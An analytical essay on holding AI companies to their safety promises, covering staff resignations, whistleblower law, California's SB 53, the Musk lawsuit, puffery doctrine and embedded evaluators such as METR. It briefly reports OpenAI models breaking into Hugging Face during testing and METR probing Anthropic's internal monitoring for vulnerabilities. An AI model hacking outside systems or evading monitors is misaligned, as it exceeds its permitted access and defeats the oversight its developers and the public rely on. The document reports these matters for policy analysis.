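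When an organisation gets worse, people can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman calls these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would also have complained most effectively. For example, when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the parents most likely to push for improvement.

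A company's promises can weaken in the same way. Suppose an AI company has 30 researchers who would resign over a broken safety promise, each resignation would cost it $3 million in delays and recruitment, and breaking the promise would earn it $60 million. If all 30 threaten to leave together, the company would lose $90 million by breaking the promise, so it should keep it. But if 12 of them have already left, one at a time, over earlier disappointments, the other 18 can threaten a loss of only $54 million, which is less than the company would earn. The first 12 resignations cost the company $36 million but didn't protect this promise, because keeping it would not have brought those people back. The threat of leaving restrains managers most when many people make it together, before the decision, and say what would persuade them to stay.

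The people who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly left separately. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, that nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left within several months. Longterm Wiki gives the figure as 14 of about 30. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", according to Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount*.

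Safety staff are also a small part of the workforce. According to Mentat, the columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 of them at four leading AI companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. By contrast, over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter that brought Altman back. Safety researchers can therefore seldom stop a company by leaving unless other engineers would leave too, although a few people who are very hard to replace may have disproportionate influence.

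### Five campaigns, 2018 to 2025

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its AI Principles. The protesters had skills that rivals wanted, and they had asked for something specific that Google could do fairly cheaply. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although internal emails showed that the company expected it to grow.

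Google's published limits on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. By the time they ended, protest had become riskier for employees, because the company had dismissed dozens of them in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Resignations such as Alex Turner's did not stop Google's classified work for the Pentagon in 2026.

The OpenAI employees' letter of November 2023 worked within days. Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave credible, and the signatories made it jointly and with a clear condition. But the letter weakened the nonprofit's control, which was supposed to protect the charter. Some signatories probably believed the mission would do better with the company intact, though many also had shares to sell.

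In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Within a week OpenAI had dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises. Like Google in 2018, it could meet the demand quickly and without giving up much.

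The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of AI's dangers are not illegal. They asked companies to end bans on criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. No leading company seems to have accepted all of these requests, but lawmakers later took up part of the argument.

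In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's planned restructuring. They argued that the nonprofit's control was fundamental to the mission and had helped OpenAI recruit people who wanted to work for humanity's benefit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the company had used its Charter as "a smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff. Less than a month later, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The brief was probably a minor influence, because the attorneys general had much more power to bring that about. But former staff, unlike most outsiders, could testify to what OpenAI had told its recruits.

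### The resignations of 2026

Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that several safeguards researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that week because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI continued with the advertisements, and two weeks later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

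Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, got far more attention when he resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon was not exposing a hidden breach. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

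Senior people at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but published a plan to keep building. Few companies let staff speak this freely, but managers can also get used to dissent. Hirschman noticed this in the US government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war became recognised dissenters, so their colleagues expected their objections and could discount them. Anthropic did delay its next training run in November, after weeks of public pressure. Coxon probably contributed to that pressure, but it is impossible to say how much.

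David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he thought AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and then fixing their faults "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson also wrote that three and a half years had made him one of its longest-serving employees, so very few of his colleagues can have been there long enough to compare its conduct with its early promises.

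### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

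The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

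OpenAI has not said publicly what the three researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. Both may be partly true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing what the job seemed to require. Either way, the remaining staff need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In their letter, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, so it could review the evidence confidentially and report whether the rule was clear.

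### Should people who care about safety leave?

On the day the letter appeared, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he accepts that insiders have much more information and far greater resources than the public, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns them about motivated reasoning, because he spent years telling himself that others would fix the problem in time.

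In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how well-meaning people at Anthropic can find it easier to justify compromises on safety. If they believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. The commitment that should lead them to defend the charter then helps them excuse departures from it. Zarkesh, who left in 2026, adds that few people leave Anthropic, so few get to see it from outside.

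In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, makes a case for staying. He argues that ten thoughtful people with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the danger even at an irresponsible company, especially if outsiders do research they can use. Some work can also only be done inside a company. After years of research on catastrophic risk, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

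Whether it is better to stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone whose objections have changed decisions gives up more by leaving than someone whose presence mainly reassures the public. People who leave can still have influence. Hirschman pointed out that when an organisation's output affects everyone, people who leave still have to live with it, which gives them a reason to keep fighting from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he doubts there will be the political will to restrain AI while only the companies can see their most advanced work.

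### What keeps employees quiet

Company shares give employees one reason to keep quiet. An employee with $2 million in unvested shares, which are not yet theirs to keep, would lose all of them by resigning, and could lose some of their value by staying and giving a warning that lowers the share price. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Shares can also make employees freer to object, because someone who has already sold enough of them no longer needs the job.

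Companies need confidentiality terms to protect secrets such as model weights. But the terms are often so broad that an employee can't tell whether describing a skipped test would breach them, so the safest response is to say nothing.

Foreign staff have more to lose by speaking out. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A lawsuit over retaliation takes far longer, so the worker may have to leave before it ends. Dismissal can also interrupt an application for permanent residence.

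### What whistleblowers reveal, and what it costs them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Where someone other than management exposed the fraud, it was an employee in 17% of cases, an auditor in 10% and the SEC in 7%. These figures somewhat understate the role of auditors, since frauds they prevent never appear in the sample. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported a larger gap in 2024. Tips exposed 43% of the workplace frauds in its study, and just over half of the tips came from employees, while external audits exposed 3%. However, many of those cases involved staff stealing from their employer, which is a different problem from a company breaking its word.

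Estimates of retaliation vary widely. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. In Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveys of American workers, 44% of those who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79% said so in 2020. In a 2010 US government survey, about a third of federal employees who had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. The surveys measure perceived retaliation, and most of their cases were minor compared with a major corporate fraud. Someone who publicly accuses a leading AI company probably faces a risk closer to the 82% figure.

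Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. When a researcher reports a skipped safety test, there is usually no recovered money to share.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes protections written for AI staff. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at the companies that train the largest models. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than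 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

The company may not punish such an employee for telling the authorities or a responsible manager, or use a contract to prevent it. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give the person who reported a monthly update. Because the Act requires these developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an employee can report a company for ignoring its own. These are the likely results in some typical cases:

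| Who speaks, and about what | To whom | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher, about a specific catastrophic danger | The attorney general or a responsible manager | Yes |
| A safety researcher, about the same danger | METR or a newspaper | No |
| A safety researcher, about a big developer ignoring its framework | The attorney general | Yes |
| A safety researcher, about a company openly weakening its framework | The attorney general | Probably not |
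| An engineer who trains models, about a specific catastrophic danger | The attorney general | Probably not |

The protections therefore help more when behaviour departs from the text than when managers rewrite it. They also do not cover contractors. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law.

Federal whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of financial misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection in their own right when the company listed in November, and it could cover a report that the company had misled investors about safety. SEC rules also forbid agreements that stop people from reporting to the agency, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's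 agreements did this. Under a 2016 law, people can disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. Longterm Wiki lists three Republican and three Democratic backers, but there is no sign that it has become law. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law, and would stop employers from making them waive that right. It would cover only reports made to the government or inside the company, so it would not protect posts like Coxon's.

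## Can courts, regulators and outside evaluators enforce a stated value?

An employee who reports a broken promise needs somebody with the power to act on the report. For most published values, nobody outside the organisation has that power, because a court will hear a claim only from someone with standing (the legal right to bring it). Charitable purposes are the main exception, though the right to enforce them belongs mostly to one public official.

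### Why so few people can enforce a charity's purpose

Shareholders can sue a company's directors because they own part of the company. Nobody owns a charity, and the people it serves are usually too numerous and too loosely defined for any one of them to have a claim on its money. If a shelter wastes its funds, no particular homeless person has lost something a court could give back. American states therefore give the attorney general the job of suing on the public's behalf.

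A charity's own directors can usually sue too, and so can some donors who attached conditions to their gifts. Ordinary donors generally can't, because they have given the money away. This limit protects charities from being sued by every disappointed supporter, but it leaves enforcement to an official who has many other duties and can decline a case. OpenAI's restructuring was unusual in attracting the attention of two attorneys general.

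Elon Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued as a donor to enforce its purpose. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and then profiting from it, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no conditions and that he therefore had no charitable trust to enforce.

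After a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disregarded its view, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case on 18 May 2026. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Murray and Andhov (2026) expect an appeal court to consider only a narrow question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

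No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. The verdict also shows why suing over drift is difficult. The jury evidently thought that Musk had known about the conduct for more than three years before he sued. A donor who sued in 2019, when OpenAI first took investors, would have been attacking a fairly defensible revision, but one who waited until the departures from its purpose were obvious might well be told it was too late. Deadlines are reasonable, since memories fade and other people invest in reliance on a change, but they suit a single act, such as the sale of a hospital, better than a purpose that shifts over a decade. California reduces this problem by giving its attorney general ten years to bring such a case.

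Murray and Andhov think the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was an awkward enforcer because he had launched a rival AI company about a year and a half before suing. But a case like this is very expensive, so the few private people who can afford one will often have motives of their own.

### When is a published value a legal promise?

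Most companies aren't charities, so anyone who wants to hold them to their values needs another legal basis. Contract law rarely works, because a contract needs an exchange, and nobody has given the company anything in return for a sentence on its website. Courts sometimes enforce a clear promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. But a person who relied on "we put safety first" would struggle to show what the company had promised.

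Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company meant to deceive. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had told users of Apple's Safari browser it would not place tracking cookies on their computers, then placed them. The FTC could demand a penalty only because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the agency usually gets an order to stop and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

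State law can also apply to ethical claims. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public assurances about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that such assurances could be commercial speech, so the laws against false advertising could apply to them. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether the statements were false. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits under these laws to plaintiffs who can show that they lost money or property themselves, which Kasky had not claimed.

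The main obstacle to these cases is the doctrine of puffery. Courts assume that reasonable people don't rely on a company's vague praise of itself, such as "the best coffee in town", so the company can't be liable for it. The doctrine also covers many corporate statements about ethics, as a ruling on Hewlett-Packard shows.

Hewlett-Packard revised its code of ethics and publicised it after a spying scandal in 2006. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company concluded that he had broken the code, partly through inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union's pension fund sued under securities law, arguing that the company had misled investors by promoting standards its chief executive ignored. In January 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim. It held that the code was aspirational, that its statements were too vague to verify, and that adopting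 a code does not imply that everyone always obeys it. The judges also worried that ruling otherwise could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

That worry is reasonable. If every breach of a code exposed a company to a lawsuit, companies would stop publishing codes, or publish emptier ones. But the ruling also rewards empty codes. Suppose one AI company announces that it "tests its models with great care", and another that "independent experts test every model for at least 30 days before release". Both then release a model after ten days of testing. They behaved the same way, and the second company gave its customers more information, but only the second made a claim that a court can easily find false. A lawyer trying to reduce the second company's risk would advise it to copy the first company's wording.

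The risk also depends on whether a statement describes the present or the future:

| Statement | Can a court check it? | Likely treatment if the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "We build AI for everyone's benefit" | No | Puffery |
| "We will spend a fifth of our budget on safety" | Yes, but only later | Deceptive mainly if the company never meant to do it |
| "Outside experts have tested this model for 30 days" | Yes | Deceptive if it matters to customers |

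OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team belongs in the middle row, because a company that breaks a promise did not necessarily lie when it made it. Legal risk is therefore lowest for the grandest statements and highest for factual reports about current practice, which outsiders need most.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Legislators can reduce this reward for vagueness by requiring companies to publish a specific policy and follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act.

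| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| May it weaken the framework? | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must tell the regulator and still meet the code and the AI Act |
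| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies most strictly to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. It forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This is a kind of deception law for AI safety, and it doesn't require anyone to show that a customer was misled.

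SB 53 is weakened by letting each company write its own rules. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't set the thresholds, so a company that expects to break a rule can loosen it first. A company can also choose which document it must follow under the Act. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later, was in the voluntary policy.

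New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. California's bill had also become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The bill lost a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030.

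The European code sets a firmer minimum. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, hold back if a model exceeds it, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. But signing is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and must persuade the regulator that its own method is good enough.

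California can demand at most $1 million for one violation, while the European maximum for OpenAI would be about $600 million, based on Murray and Andhov's figure of more than $20 billion for its 2025 revenue. At that rate, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A company weighing costs and benefits would rarely delay a product to avoid the Californian fine alone, although the embarrassment of a public case might harm it much more.

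There seems to be no public record yet of a fine under any of these frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and so controlled how clear it was, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods.

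The July breach of Hugging Face should have been an ideal test, but SB 53 did not cover it, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is largely because the Act generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks it was a mistake to leave such an incident out.

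California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but the accusation of misleading people suggests that what an AI company says about its safety can matter in court even when a law about safety frameworks doesn't apply.

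### Evaluators inside the company

All these laws depend on someone finding out what a company does. An attorney general can demand documents after an incident, but a regulator who hears nothing before the incident can't prevent it.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement regardless of what its rivals did.

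Anthropic moved fairly quickly, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work and would publish its results. It had also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei confirmed that the work had started and proposed that the law require both auditing and embedded evaluators. He also argued that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

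### What an evaluator must be able to see, publish and refuse

Outside evaluators need more than access to a finished model. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and, according to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, warned that a reliable judgement would require access to the final version and the chance to give it extra training, which can bring out hidden abilities. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says an evaluator may need a model's weights to repeat a test and should also examine the software around the model, because good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so an evaluator who arrived just before release would have been too late.

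Evaluators with deeper access have found vulnerabilities that companies missed. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A later three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also uncovered several.

Publishing is harder because, although Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.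 Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR found that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic's August report shows why outsiders need access to the private material. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate as an estimate, but it hid how close the company was to a doubling, the pace of progress at which its strictest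 duties begin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but says that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

An evaluator also needs to be able to refuse, especially when asked to endorse a conclusion it doubts. Financial auditors have useful protection. They can give a negative opinion or resign, and a listed American company must promptly disclose its auditor's departure and any recent disagreements over the accounts. METR has publicly declined to endorse some of Anthropic's reasoning, but its refusal has no legal consequence, so Anthropic could still release the model.

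### How other companies responded

Other companies have made similar but looser commitments. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

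The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with a firm that sees very little.

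Some of the signatories had already given outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment early in the year, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. Voluntary access can therefore work well, at least in a short trial. But evaluators also rely on staff who feel free to talk to them, and the disputed dismissals at OpenAI may make staff more careful about what they say.

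### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

SE Gyges, probably the harshest critic of Anthropic's plan, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared office that hosts some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

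Some of this is too harsh. METR is funded by donations, refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies, and has a policy of disclosing any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. It secured commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could survive without Anthropic's goodwill. METR has also criticised Anthropic on important points in its reviews, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Gyges is right about revocation. An evaluator that can lose access by being too critical has a reason to hold back, and outsiders can't tell whether it is doing so.

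Money is a more direct concern with Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, far more than METR has. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses to use AI, and set up a joint group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its clients. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A firm with such a large commercial partnership seems unlikely to meet that standard fully, even if its individual evaluators are scrupulous. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how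 they should report.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report accurately. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

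Repeating an AI evaluator's work would be harder than repeating a smokestack measurement, because the risk from an AI model is much harder to measure. The payment system would be easier to copy. The main regulator of America's national banks gets most of its money from fees the banks pay, but a bank can't choose its examiner, withhold the fee or end the examination. AI companies could fund their evaluators in the same way if a public body collected the money and appointed the evaluators. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.
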